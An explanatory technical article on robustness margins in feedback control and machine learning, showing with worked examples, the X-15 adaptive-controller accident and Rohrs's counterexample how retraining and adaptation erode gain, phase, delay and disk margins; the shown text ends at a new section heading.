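# Robustness margins for systems whose behaviour changes under retraining

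## What is a robustness margin, and what does retraining do to it?

A robustness margin is the size of the smallest disturbance or modelling error that makes a system lose a property its designers want it to keep. The idea comes from control engineering, where the property is usually stability and engineers use margins as safety factors when they design controllers for aircraft, disk drives and rockets. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, note that these margins are part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's regulations. In machine learning, one such margin is the size of the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, give it a different label.

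A classical margin describes a fixed system, but learned systems rarely stay fixed. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets automatically from data. Developers retrain a network when new data come in, or fine-tune it by training it further, usually on a smaller dataset. They also store its parameters at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), or edit a few of them directly. Each of these changes is an update, and a margin measured before an update is the margin of the system that the update replaced.

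### Feedback and the classical margins

A feedback controller measures what a device is doing, compares that with what the device should be doing, and acts on the difference. Control engineers call the device the plant. With cruise control, the plant is the car, and the controller opens the throttle when the car drops below the set speed. The system is stable if the car returns to the set speed after a hill or a gust of wind, and unstable if each correction overshoots by more than the last.

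Overshoot comes from acting strongly on late information. Suppose a shower's hot water takes five seconds to arrive. Someone who turns the tap, feels no change and turns it further will soon find the water too hot. Turning the tap less would prevent this, and so would a shorter pipe. In a control loop, engineers measure how strongly the loop reacts (its gain) and how late it reacts (its phase).

Control engineers imagine cutting the feedback loop open, sending in a sine wave and measuring what comes back. The loop transfer function $L(s)$ describes the plant and the controller together. Setting $s = j\omega$, where $\omega$ is the wave's frequency in radians per second and $j$ is the square root of −1, gives a complex number. Its length is the factor by which the loop amplifies the wave, and its angle is the shift in timing, in degrees of a cycle. Feedback subtracts the returning wave from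 the input. If the wave comes back at its original size and half a cycle (180°) late, which means $L(j\omega) = -1$, the subtraction puts it back in step with the original, and the oscillation continues without any outside input. A stable loop becomes unstable when a change in it brings $L$ to −1 at some frequency, and the classical margins all measure how large that change has to be.

The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can grow before this happens. Engineers find it by checking how far the amplification is below one at the frequency where the lag is 180°. They usually convert the factor to decibels, 20 times its base-10 logarithm, so a doubling is about 6 dB. (Some loops also go unstable when the gain falls, so they have a lower gain margin as well.) The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop can tolerate at the gain crossover frequency, where its amplification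 is exactly one. The course page *Stability margins* works through a loop that can tolerate either an elevenfold increase in gain (20.8 dB) or about 45° of extra phase lag. If the controller's gain rises by a factor of 3.16, that loop loses 10 dB, about half its gain margin, and its phase margin also shrinks.

The delay margin is the largest delay a loop can tolerate. A delay of $\tau$ seconds shifts a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $\tau\omega$ radians, so the delay margin equals the phase margin in radians divided by the gain crossover frequency. An exercise in *Delay and delay margin*, a page from the same course, has a loop with a phase margin of about 100° and a delay margin of 3.49 seconds. Raising the gain tenfold reduces the phase margin only to 85°, but it also raises the crossover frequency tenfold, so the delay margin falls by more than nine tenths, to 0.296 seconds. Checking only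 the phase margin would miss this loss. The delay margin matters particularly for learned controllers, because a retrained network that takes longer to compute its output uses up some of it.

Engineers decide how much margin is enough by convention. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) gives 6 dB in either direction and 45° as typical requirements. A NASA technical bulletin gives 6 dB and 30° as current best practice for launch vehicles, counting only rigid-body motion.

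### Why two good margins can hide a bad one

The gain margin is calculated with the phase held fixed, and the phase margin with the gain held fixed, but real plants differ from their models in both at once. Seiler and colleagues give an example of a loop with a phase margin of 45° and a gain margin that runs from 0.2 to 2.1, which meets the usual requirements for both. A small change in gain combined with a small change in phase still destabilises it. The curve that $L(j\omega)$ traces in the complex plane stays well away from −1 along the two paths used to measure the classical margins, but comes close to −1 between them.

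They add that a computer optimising over a rich class of controllers can improve the gain margin and the phase margin while making the loop less robust to combined changes. Engineers who designed by hand, with graphs, avoided this problem because their controllers were too simple to allow it. The remark bears directly on learned controllers, since neural networks are about as rich a class as anyone uses.

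The disk margin closes this gap. It multiplies the loop by a complex factor $f$, whose length is a change of gain and whose angle is a change of phase, and lets $f$ range over a disk around the value 1:

$$f = \frac{1 + \frac{1-\sigma}{2}\,\delta}{1 - \frac{1+\sigma}{2}\,\delta}, \qquad |\delta| < \alpha .$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the size of the disk. The skew $\sigma$ tilts it towards increases or decreases of gain; with $\sigma = 0$ the gain can rise and fall by the same factor. The disk margin is the largest $\alpha$ for which the loop stays stable for every $f$ in the disk. Seiler and colleagues prove that it equals

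$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{1}{\max_\omega \left| S(j\omega) + \frac{\sigma - 1}{2} \right|}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1+L}.$$

The modified loop reaches the edge of stability when $1 + fL = 0$. For zero skew, $f = (2+\delta)/(2-\delta)$, and substituting this and rearranging gives $(S - \tfrac12)\,\delta = 1$. The smallest magnitude of $\delta$ that satisfies this is one divided by the largest value of $|S - \tfrac12|$ over all frequencies. The corresponding $\delta$ also gives the worst-case combination of gain and phase that destabilises the loop.

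In one of their examples, the loop $25/(s^3 + 10s^2 + 10s + 10)$ can take a gain increase by a factor of 3.6 or a phase change of 29.1°. Its disk margin at zero skew is 0.46, and the breaking factor they compute is $f = 1.128 - 0.483j$, which is 23% more gain together with 23° more lag. The phase change alone is within the phase margin, though not by much, and the gain change alone is far below the gain margin.

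A disk margin $\alpha$ guarantees separate gain and phase margins. For zero skew, the gain can vary by a factor of $(2+\alpha)/(2-\alpha)$ up or down, or the phase by $2\arctan(\alpha/2)$. Junnarkar and colleagues require a disk margin of 0.353 in their experiments, which gives a gain factor of $2.353/1.647 = 1.43$, or 3.1 dB, and a phase margin of 20.0°, hence their round figures of 3 dB and 20°. However, a loop with separate margins of 3 dB and 20° may have a disk margin far below 0.353, as the loop that passes at 45° shows.

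### One loop, before and after retraining

Take a loop simple enough to work out on paper:

$$L(s) = \frac{k}{s(s+1)^2}.$$

It could represent a motor that turns a dish to a chosen angle, with a one-second lag in the drive and another in the sensor. The number $k$ combines the motor's strength with the strength of the controller's reaction. Suppose the controller has a single learned parameter and training has set $k$ to 0.5.

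The factor $s$ contributes a lag of 90° at every frequency, and each factor $(s+1)$ contributes $\arctan\omega$. The total reaches 180° at $\omega = 1$, where the amplification is $k/2$. The gain margin is therefore $2/k$, which is 4, or 12 dB. The amplification is one at $\omega \approx 0.42$, where the lag is about 136°, so the phase margin is about 44°. Both margins exceed NASA's 6 dB and 30°, but the phase margin is about a degree short of the 45° rule of thumb.

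Now the developers retrain the controller on new data, perhaps because users complained that the dish was slow, and $k$ comes out at 1.2.

| | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gain margin | 4 (12 dB) | 1.67 (4.4 dB) |
| Phase margin | 44° | 15.5° |
| Delay margin | 1.8 s | 0.36 s |
| Disk margin, zero skew | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Separate margins that the disk margin guarantees | 6.1 dB, 38° | 2.1 dB, 14° |

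The new loop is still stable. Someone who tests it by moving the dish will see it swing a few times and settle, and will probably report that it is faster. But it no longer meets a 6 dB requirement, and its disk margin is below the 0.353 minimum set by Junnarkar and colleagues. If the real motor is 70% stronger than the model, the loop stays comfortably stable with the old controller but becomes unstable with the new one. The same happens with slightly more than a third of a second of extra delay.

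Retraining multiplied the gain by 2.4, which reduced the gain margin from 4 to 4/2.4, or about 1.67. Errors in the plant and changes in the controller use up the same margin, so whatever an update uses is no longer available for the modelling errors that the margin was meant to cover.

### The general form of a margin

All of these quantities have four ingredients: a property, a threshold at which the property counts as lost, a set of perturbations, and a measure of how big a perturbation is. Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the system, $\Delta$ for the set of perturbations, $J(\theta,\delta)$ for a score of how well the system keeps the property under a perturbation $\delta$, and $c$ for the threshold. The margin is then

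$$m(\theta) = \inf\{\, \mathrm{size}(\delta) : \delta \in \Delta,\ J(\theta,\delta) < c \,\}.$$

The symbol inf means the smallest value, or the limit the values approach if none is smallest. For stability, the score is yes or no. For a language model, the score might be the share of harmful requests the model refuses, with a threshold the developer picks. A specification consists of the property, its threshold and the inputs used to judge it.

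A margin's numerical value means little without the other ingredients. The dish with $k = 0.5$ has a margin of 4, 44°, 1.8 seconds or 0.68, and all four figures describe the same loop losing the same property.

The size of any perturbation that breaks the property is an upper bound on the margin, and the size of the set covered by a certificate is a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that a specification holds over a whole stated set of inputs or parameters. For a linear loop with one channel, the disk-margin formula gives equal upper and lower bounds, because the proof covers everything inside the disk and the breaking factor lies on its edge. For neural networks, there is usually a gap between the bounds, and it can be wide.

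Image classifiers show the gap well. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, define the input margin of a classifier at an image $x$ as the size of the smallest change that alters its decision:

$$d_{in}(x) = \inf\{\, \|\delta\|_p : \hat y(x+\delta) \neq \hat y(x) \,\},$$

where $\hat y$ is the label that the classifier assigns. The property is "same label as before". The perturbations are all possible changes to the pixels, and the measure of size is a norm, a rule for condensing many pixel changes into one number. Ngnawé and colleagues mostly use the largest change to any single pixel value. Someone who used the root of the sum of squares would get different margins, and possibly a different ranking of which images are fragile. An image counts as non-robust if its margin is at or below a threshold, for which they take 8/255, eight steps on the usual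 255-step scale of pixel brightness.

Computing this margin exactly is intractable for deep networks in general. Researchers can instead search for a nearby image that gets a different label, and the distance to that image is an upper bound on the margin. Ngnawé and colleagues searched with an attack designed to find the smallest change that alters the label, using 10,000 test images for each of a range of classifiers. As a check, they compared the share of images that came out as robust with the share that withstood a standard set of other attacks. The two shares differed by 1.3 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. This agreement is reassuring about the search, but both shares come from attacks, so a stronger attack could lower them.

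The search is slow, so they looked for a faster way to estimate the input margin. A classifier computes a score for each category, and finding the gap between its two highest scores requires almost no extra computation. In most of the classifiers they tested, which developers had trained to resist attacks, this gap tracked the input margin closely, with rank correlations of up to 0.86. It did not in two classifiers, both from research on training methods that enlarge input margins directly. A change of training method can therefore leave a classifier with reasonably large input margins but make the score gap an unreliable estimate of them, so anyone who relies on the gap has to validate it again after such an update.

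### Three questions that retraining raises

The simplest question after an update is what the new system's version margin is, meaning the margin of one fixed version of a system against changes in its inputs, its environment or its plant. In the dish example, the version margin in gain fell from 4 to 1.67. The engineer finds the new margin by repeating the old calculation on the new loop. The difficulty is the amount of work, which grows with the number of updates and the effort each measurement takes.

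A developer may want to know before retraining how much change is safe. The old system's update tolerance is how far its parameters can move before a stated property fails. From $k = 0.5$, the parameter can rise by 1.5 before the loop goes unstable, by 0.5 before the gain margin drops below 6 dB, and by about 0.27 before the phase margin drops below 30°. The retraining raised it by 0.7, so the loop stayed stable but failed both margin requirements.

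In this loop, the gain margin of 4 is both the version margin against a stronger motor and the factor by which the learned parameter can grow before the loop goes unstable. The two quantities are easy to confuse here because they are equal, and they are equal because the loop's only parameter multiplies the plant's gain. In a network with millions of parameters, there is no such match. A classifier might have large input margins on every test image and still lose them after a slight change to its parameters, or have small input margins that hardly change however long someone fine-tunes it.

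Update tolerance is also a worst-case figure. If an update exceeds it, the new version is no longer guaranteed to meet the requirement, but it may still do so. For example, lowering $k$ from 0.5 to 0.1 is a change of 0.4, which is beyond the tolerance for the 30° requirement, yet it makes every margin in the table larger (and the dish very slow). Only experiments can show whether ordinary training tends to move in the harmful directions.

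The margin also depends on whether repeated retraining settles. Suppose that $k$ starts at 0.5 and each round of retraining raises it by 20%. Each update is modest compared with the previous version, but the fourth takes $k$ to 1.04 and the gain margin below 6 dB, and the eighth takes $k$ to 2.15 and makes the loop unstable. Now suppose that each round moves $k$ halfway towards 0.9. The first step, from 0.5 to 0.7, is a 40% change, twice as large as before, but $k$ never passes 0.9 and the gain margin never falls below 6.9 dB. The size of a single update therefore does not distinguish the two cases. Comparing each version with a fixed earlier baseline would at least reveal the drift, but predicting it requires a model of how each version shapes the data and decisions that produce the next.

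### Which classical assumptions fail

The formulas above assume a linear system whose equations do not change with time. Rockets do not fully meet this assumption, because they get lighter as they burn fuel. *Time Domain Stability Margin Assessment*, by Clements, describes how engineers produced the baseline margins for NASA's Space Launch System by linearising the equations of motion and calculating gain and phase margins from the resulting model. This method leaves out how the dynamics change during the flight. Engineers can instead simulate the flight and increase the gain or the delay in steps until the vehicle becomes unstable. Slides from NASA describe a version of this method that gives a margin for every second of the ascent. According to the same slides, an adaptive element that adjusts the controller in flight can ideally recover up to 6 dB of gain margin, but it can also reduce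 the phase margin by an undetermined amount.

Still, a rocket changes on a schedule, and its engineers can simulate the whole ascent before launch, whereas retraining depends on data that do not exist yet. Even under laboratory conditions, a controller may no longer meet its disk margin after a training step, as Junnarkar and colleagues point out. Their method therefore follows each training step with a step that enforces the margin.

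The next assumption to fail is that the model is known. The disk-margin formula needs $L(j\omega)$ at every frequency, and $L$ contains the plant. Effects missing from the model can matter more than anything in it. *Delay and delay margin* gives the example of a simple loop that stays stable at any gain without delay, but becomes unstable at a gain of about 8.4 with a delay of 0.2 seconds. Seiler and colleagues compare measured responses from many hard disk drives with the simple model engineers use for design. The model fits well up to 2 or 3 radians per second (on a rescaled frequency axis, since the true one is proprietary), but above that the real drives vary in both gain and phase. A phase margin of 45° might be enough for a controller that works below that range, but it will not be enough for a faster one. Retraining for speed can therefore push a loop into frequencies where its model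 is wrong, while the computed margin stays the same.

For a classifier or a language model, the situation is almost the reverse. The developer has every parameter of the network and can run it at will, but has no model of what lies outside it, such as the people who type the requests or the cameras that take the pictures, so there is no plant in the control engineer's sense to put into a formula.

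The most important unstated assumption, though, is that a few perturbations cover what can go wrong. Engineers know from decades of experience how far gain and phase each tend to be off, but problems arise once there are more than these two quantities to consider. Pei and Newsom, in *Robust Stability Analysis of the Space Launch System Control Design*, describe the classical procedure as breaking the feedback loops one at a time and varying gain or phase separately. Seiler and colleagues apply that procedure to a simplified spinning satellite with two input channels. Each channel on its own has an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 90°, about as good as margins get. But lowering one channel's gain by 10% while raising the other's by 10% makes the satellite unstable. The disk margin is 2 for each channel alone, but only 0.0997 when both can vary together.

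A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and a modern network has millions or billions of parameters, so checking them one at a time proves almost nothing, and a change to many of them has to be summarized by a single measure of size. People can look at a changed image and judge whether the change is small, but they can't do this in weight space, which has one dimension for each parameter. In many common networks, a developer can multiply the parameters feeding into one layer by ten and divide those leading out of it by ten, and the network will compute exactly the same function despite having moved a long way in weight space. A change of the same length in another direction might break it. An update tolerance measured as plain distance therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of parameters the network happens to have.

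## What did adaptive control learn about margins that move?

An aircraft's control surfaces have far more effect in dense air at high speed than in thin air, so an autopilot with one fixed gain is too weak in some conditions or too strong in others. In the 1950s engineers began to build autopilots that adjusted their own gains in flight. This is adaptive control, in which a controller changes its parameters while it runs, based on how the plant has just responded. Each adjustment is a small update that nobody inspects before it takes effect.

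### An autopilot with no gain margin

Between 1959 and 1968, NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15 rocket aircraft to the edge of space. One of them, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive control system called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a gain changer that raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then held the oscillation below a preset size. A conventional designer would have left a margin of at least 6 dB below that point. The MH-96's designers gave up almost all of that margin, and in return they did not need an accurate model of the aircraft, because the onset of oscillation showed where the limit was.

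For the most part, the system flew well. In a simulator, it gave acceptable handling even with aerodynamic coefficients that made the aircraft impossible to fly unaided, and NASA's engineers judged it superior to the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere. But the gain drifted above and below its target. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's own commands pushed it too low. On re-entry it was often too high, because it had climbed to its maximum where there was almost no air, and slack in the mechanical linkages then hid the oscillation that should have lowered it.

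Large commands caused a worse problem. The actuators could move the tail surfaces at no more than 26° per second, and a command for a faster rate saturated the electronics and masked the frequencies the gain changer monitored. The gain changer then raised the gain further. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams was flying the X-15-3 when an experimental probe began arcing a minute after launch. It disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes, Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The aircraft's heading drifted, the control room had no display of heading, and at 230,000 feet the X-15-3 entered a spin at Mach 5. It came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down in a steep dive, and Adams still had a good chance of landing, according to NASA's *Michael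 J. Adams*. Then the MH-96, the aircraft's adaptive controller, went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. This kept the gain changer from lowering the pitch gain as the air thickened. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later and Adams died.

Investigators have disagreed about the causes of the spin. The accident board concluded that Adams let the aircraft drift because of distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experiments. They gave more weight to the electrical fault and to ground control's failure to abort the flight despite clear signs of malfunction. Both groups concluded that the adaptive system's oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and Barshi and colleagues add that Adams could probably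 have prevented it by switching the system off. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

The X-15's earlier, non-adaptive system also had a residual oscillation when its gain was high, as Tremant (1962) reported in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*. But someone had chosen that gain, whereas the MH-96's gain depended on a measurement that saturation could corrupt.

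### Model-reference adaptive control

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had adaptation laws with proofs of stability. In model-reference adaptive control, the designer specifies a simple reference model that responds to commands as the controlled system should. The controller then adjusts its parameters until the system behaves like the model.

Take a plant with output $y$ and control input $u$ that obeys $\dot y = -ay + bu$, where the dot means rate of change. The designer does not know $a$ or $b$, but knows that $b$ is positive. The reference model is $\dot y_m = -3y_m + 3r$, where $r$ is the command, and the controller is

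$$u = k_r r + k_y y .$$

The parameter $k_r$ sets how strongly the controller reacts to the command and $k_y$ how strongly it reacts to the output. The error is $e = y - y_m$, and the adaptation law is

$$\dot k_r = -\gamma\, r\, e, \qquad \dot k_y = -\gamma\, y\, e .$$

If the output is above the model's while the command is positive, $k_r$ falls. The adaptation gain $\gamma$ sets the speed of learning.

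The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that works like stored energy: if it can never grow, the system cannot run away. Some values $k_r^*$ and $k_y^*$ would make the plant match the model exactly. The proof adds the squared error to the squared distance of the parameters from those values:

$$V = \tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac{b}{2\gamma}\left[(k_r - k_r^*)^2 + (k_y - k_y^*)^2\right].$$

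The derivative of $V$ contains products of the error and the parameter distances. The adaptation law cancels these terms and leaves $\dot V = -3e^2$, which is never positive. The parameters therefore stay bounded, and for bounded commands the error goes to zero, however large $\gamma$ is.

However, $\dot V$ does not contain the parameter distances, so the proof does not show that the parameters approach their ideal values. The cancellation also requires the plant to have exactly the assumed form, with no disturbance. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, lists similar conditions for discrete-time controllers, including a known delay, a limit on the plant's complexity and a known sign for its response, and calls this the ideal case.

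### Rohrs's counterexample

Charles Rohrs and three colleagues tested what happens outside the ideal case. In Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, the designer believes that the plant is $2/(s+1)$, which is the equation above with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. The true plant is

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

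The second factor equals one at zero frequency, and its transients die out about fifteen times as fast as those of the first, so it would hardly show up in slow tests. But it adds phase lag. The proof holds only if the lag stays within 90° at every frequency, and the true plant's lag passes 180° at 16.1 radians per second.

For a fixed controller, this would be harmless. With $k_y = -K$, the closed loop satisfies

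$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0 .$$

Setting $s = j\omega$ puts the edge of stability at $\omega = \sqrt{259} \approx 16.1$ and $K = (31 \times 259 - 229)/458 \approx 17.0$. Rohrs and colleagues started their simulations at $K = 0.65$. If the controller had stayed there, it would have had a gain margin of 26 (28 dB) and a phase margin of about 134°, far more than the usual requirements. They found the following with adaptation switched on and $\gamma = 1$.

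| Command | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | unstable |
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | unstable |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | output settles, $k_y$ drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | output settles, $k_y$ drifts, then unstable |

In the first run, $K$ never reached 17, and the system became unstable while the parameters were still well inside the region where a fixed controller would be stable. The adaptation law multiplies the error by a signal and integrates the product, and the controller then multiplies the result by the same signal. For a sine wave, these steps act as an amplifier whose gain grows steadily with time. At 16.1 radians per second, the controlled plant inverts the wave (a 180° lag), so the amplified wave returns in step and reinforces itself. At 8 radians per second, the lag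 is only 133°, and this reinforcement does not happen.

The drift in the last two runs has another cause, a disturbance that appears in both the measured output and the error. The adaptation law multiplies these two signals. A sine wave of amplitude $\varepsilon$ multiplied by itself averages $\varepsilon^2/2$, which is always positive, so $k_y$ moves steadily in one direction. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left at the output. Halving the disturbance would therefore make the system last four times as long, but it would still fail.

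Meanwhile the output looks normal. For a constant command, every pair of parameters on the line $k_r = \tfrac12 - k_y$ brings the output to the right value. The starting point, where the gain margin is 26, is almost exactly on this line, and the point $k_y = -17$, $k_r = 17.5$, where the gain margin is one, is also on it. Someone watching only the tracking error would see hundreds of seconds of good performance before the loop failed.

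In a commentary published with the article, the Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström argued that a better explanation was that a constant command contains only enough information to determine one parameter. The controller was adjusting two, so they could drift anywhere along a curve. He proposed a richer command, with enough energy at low frequencies to determine both. Rohrs and colleagues had already argued that the inputs that destabilised their system met the usual definition of "rich", and that even a well-excited system may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error. Both arguments hold. Åström's explanation accounts for the drift under a constant command, but the run with the 16.1 radian-per-second command failed because the excitation was at the wrong frequency.

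In the report version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives" to other methods. They softened this conclusion in the 1985 article, which accepts the algorithms where a known stable backup controller, or some other safety net, can take over.

### What replaces gain and phase margins

Gain and phase margins assume that a sine wave sent around the loop returns at the same frequency, scaled by a fixed factor and delayed by a fixed lag. An adaptive loop multiplies its signals together, which creates new frequencies and makes the scaling factor depend on the wave's size and how long it has been running. Rohrs and colleagues stress that the stability of such a system depends on its commands and disturbances. The classical margins are therefore undefined for adaptive loops, and engineers use substitutes.

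The simplest is the frozen-system margin. The engineer freezes the parameters at some moment and calculates the margins of the resulting fixed loop. This is the version margin of the current version, and it does reveal drift, falling from 26 to one in the runs with a disturbance. But it leaves out the adaptation law, which is itself a signal path.

The time-delay margin includes that path because it is the delay margin of the whole adaptive system, where "stable" means that the system's signals stay bounded. Any system, linear or not, has a delay at which it fails, so this margin is defined for nonlinear systems even though phase margin is not. Engineers usually find it by simulation, as they can for a rocket's ascent. The result holds only for the commands, disturbances and starting parameters they tried, and an untried command might break the system at a smaller delay.

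For the plant that the designer believed in, $2/(s+1)$, a small calculation shows how much the frozen margin can miss. Suppose the parameters have reached their ideal values, $k_r = 1.5$ and $k_y = -1$, and the command is constant at $r$. A small deviation in the output reaches the input directly through $k_y$, and also through the adaptation law, which integrates it. For small deviations the two paths together give an ordinary loop,

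$$L(s) = \frac{2s + 4\gamma r^2}{s(s+1)},$$

and its delay margin follows from the usual formula. For a command of 1:

| Adaptation gain $\gamma$ | Delay margin |
|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 1.21 s |
| 1 | 0.53 s |
| 10 | 0.072 s |
| 100 | 0.0075 s |

The frozen margin is 1.21 seconds in every row. With fast adaptation, the true delay margin is more than a hundred times smaller, even though the parameters, and therefore the fixed loop, are identical. Raising the command also shrinks the true margin, just as raising $\gamma$ does, because $\gamma$ and $r^2$ appear only as a product. At $\gamma = 1$, raising the command from 1 to 10 reduces the delay margin from 0.53 seconds to 0.0075 seconds.

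Theory can sometimes justify a frozen-system argument. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky combine adaptation with a controller that switches between parameter sets designed in advance. They prove that all signals stay bounded if the command varies slowly enough.

### The remedies and what they cost

Most of the remedies change the adaptation law so that it stops learning from errors that carry no useful information. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that researchers first derived many of these modifications to handle neglected dynamics, and that the guarantees in such cases are no longer global, so they may hold only near an operating point.

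A dead zone switches adaptation off when the error is small. If a disturbance of size at most $d_0$ enters the error equation, the Lyapunov calculation gives $\dot V \le -|e|\,(3|e| - d_0)$, so $V$ can grow only while $|e| < d_0/3$. The designer therefore sets the threshold at $d_0/3$. This requires knowing $d_0$, and if the estimate is too low, the drift can return. The error may also never shrink below the threshold. *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics*, a dead-zone design from 2025, obtains unusually strong robustness guarantees, but only for a special class of systems.

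Leakage adds a term that pulls the parameters back towards zero, or towards a prior guess: $\dot k_y = -\gamma(ye + \sigma k_y)$, and likewise for $k_r$. A small constant $\sigma$ stops unlimited drift, but the pull continues even when the loop is working well. In the example, under a long constant command of 1, the parameters slide along the line to the point nearest zero, $k_r = k_y = 0.25$. The output still matches the command to within a small error, but the loop now takes six times as long to respond as the reference model, and it will track the next change of command badly until the parameters have readapted.

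Projection confines the parameters to a fixed set and cancels any step that would leave it. In Rohrs's example, keeping $K$ below 8.5 would preserve a frozen gain margin of 2, or 6 dB. But that limit depends on the neglected dynamics, which the designer by assumption does not know. Rohrs and colleagues also simulated a plant whose neglected factor was $100/(s^2+8s+100)$. Its critical gain is only about 4.4, so a limit of 8.5 would not protect it. A frozen margin also would not rule out the failure at 16.1 radians per second, which happened well inside the stable region.

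Researchers did not prove until the 2010s that projection handles the counterexample for every command. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues show that all signals stay bounded, whatever the command, for a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs's. They write that most earlier responses were qualitative or local, and that many needed rich commands. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues give a similar result for linear plants with measurable internal states. Bounded signals do not imply good tracking or a margin of any particular size.

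Normalisation divides each parameter step by the size of the signals, for example by $1 + r^2 + y^2$. In the delay calculation, this replaces $4\gamma r^2$ with a quantity that never exceeds $2\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$, the delay margin then stays above 0.78 seconds for any constant command, whereas without normalisation a large command could reduce it to almost zero. Normalisation also slows learning when the signals are large, which may be when the aircraft is in trouble.

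Åström's remedy was persistent excitation, which means keeping the command varied enough to determine every parameter. This constant variation may be unwelcome on an aircraft carrying passengers or a payload, so Åström also suggested monitoring how much information the command carries and switching adaptation off when there is too little, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

A proof of robustness can guarantee very little protection. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) describes a general solution from 1988 whose bounds grow so fast with the uncertainty in the plant's parameters that they guarantee only negligible robustness. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability as long as the unmodelled part of the plant stays below a threshold that scales with the signals. When the model is a neural network, making it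 deeper or wider leaves less of the plant unmodelled, but can also lower the threshold. Nobody has yet worked out which effect is larger for a given network.

### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

The delay table suggests that engineers have to choose between learning fast and keeping a margin. L1 adaptive control, named after a mathematical norm in its stability condition, is meant to allow both. Hovakimyan, one of its developers, describes this in her slides as a separation between adaptation and robustness. The controller estimates the unknown part of the plant as fast as the computer allows, then passes its correction through a low-pass filter to keep rapid changes in the estimate from reaching the actuators. Its proponents argue that the time-delay margin then stays above a fixed positive value, however fast the estimation runs. In flight tests modelled on Rohrs's counterexample,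 an L1 controller kept a small unmanned aircraft with artificially injected dynamics stable.

Critics, among them the control theorists Petros Ioannou and Romeo Ortega, object that the filter removes the adaptation. The example plant shows why. Write it as $\dot y = -3y + 2(u + \theta y)$, where $\theta$ is the unknown parameter. With very fast estimation, the estimate of $\theta y$ follows whatever the measurements imply, which is $(\dot y + 3y)/2 - u$. The L1 controller filters $1.5r$ minus this estimate. For a filter $\omega_c/(s+\omega_c)$, substituting and rearranging gives

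$$u = -\frac{\omega_c}{2}\,y + \frac{3\omega_c}{2}\int (r - y)\,dt .$$

The estimate no longer appears, leaving a fixed proportional-integral controller whose only adjustable parameter is the filter's bandwidth $\omega_c$. On the plant $2/(s+1)$, its delay margin is 0.22 seconds for $\omega_c = 5$ and 0.13 seconds for $\omega_c = 10$.

So, at least in this simple case, the proponents are right that faster learning no longer erodes the margin, and the critics are right about why. An engineer now makes the trade-off once, at the design stage, by choosing the filter. The critics add that very fast estimation needs very small time steps and can cause numerical problems, so a designer might as well build the fixed controller directly. Real L1 systems estimate at a finite speed on nonlinear aircraft, so they only approximate the fixed controller. The flight tests show that the approach can work,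 but they cannot show whether the adaptation contributed anything unless someone flies the equivalent fixed controller under the same conditions.

### NASA and the problem of certification

NASA's work on the X-15 showed how hard it is to approve an adaptive controller in advance. The developers had studied the MH-96 adaptive controller on analogue computers and flown a system based on the same concept on an F-101 fighter. Several faults, including the slack in the linkages, appeared only when they connected the hardware to a full-size working copy of the X-15's controls. The system then met every requirement in its acceptance flights, but according to the 1971 NASA report, nobody made a serious attempt to define its total capability.

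NASA has since flown a neural-network flight controller on a modified F-15. NASA researchers have also simulated a damaged transport aircraft under a standard adaptation law and a modified one, and judged the modified law on its time-delay margin as well as its tracking. Certifiers can set a requirement on delay margin, as they did on phase margin for fixed controllers. But a delay margin found in simulation covers only the cases simulated, and Hovakimyan's slides still list verification and validation as a challenge for adaptive control.

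For the Space Launch System, NASA adds adaptation to a conventional controller whose margins engineers can calculate in the usual way. Even with that controller underneath, engineers have not determined how much the adaptive element reduces the phase margin.

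## How much and how often can a feedback controller be changed safely?

Many controllers change in steps instead of continuously. Engineers run one controller for an hour or a month, use the recorded data to design a better one, and swap it in. Between swaps the loop is fixed and has ordinary margins. A swap can go wrong if the new controller differs too much from the old one. Swapping too often can also go wrong, even if each controller is safe on its own.

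### A margin and a distance on one scale

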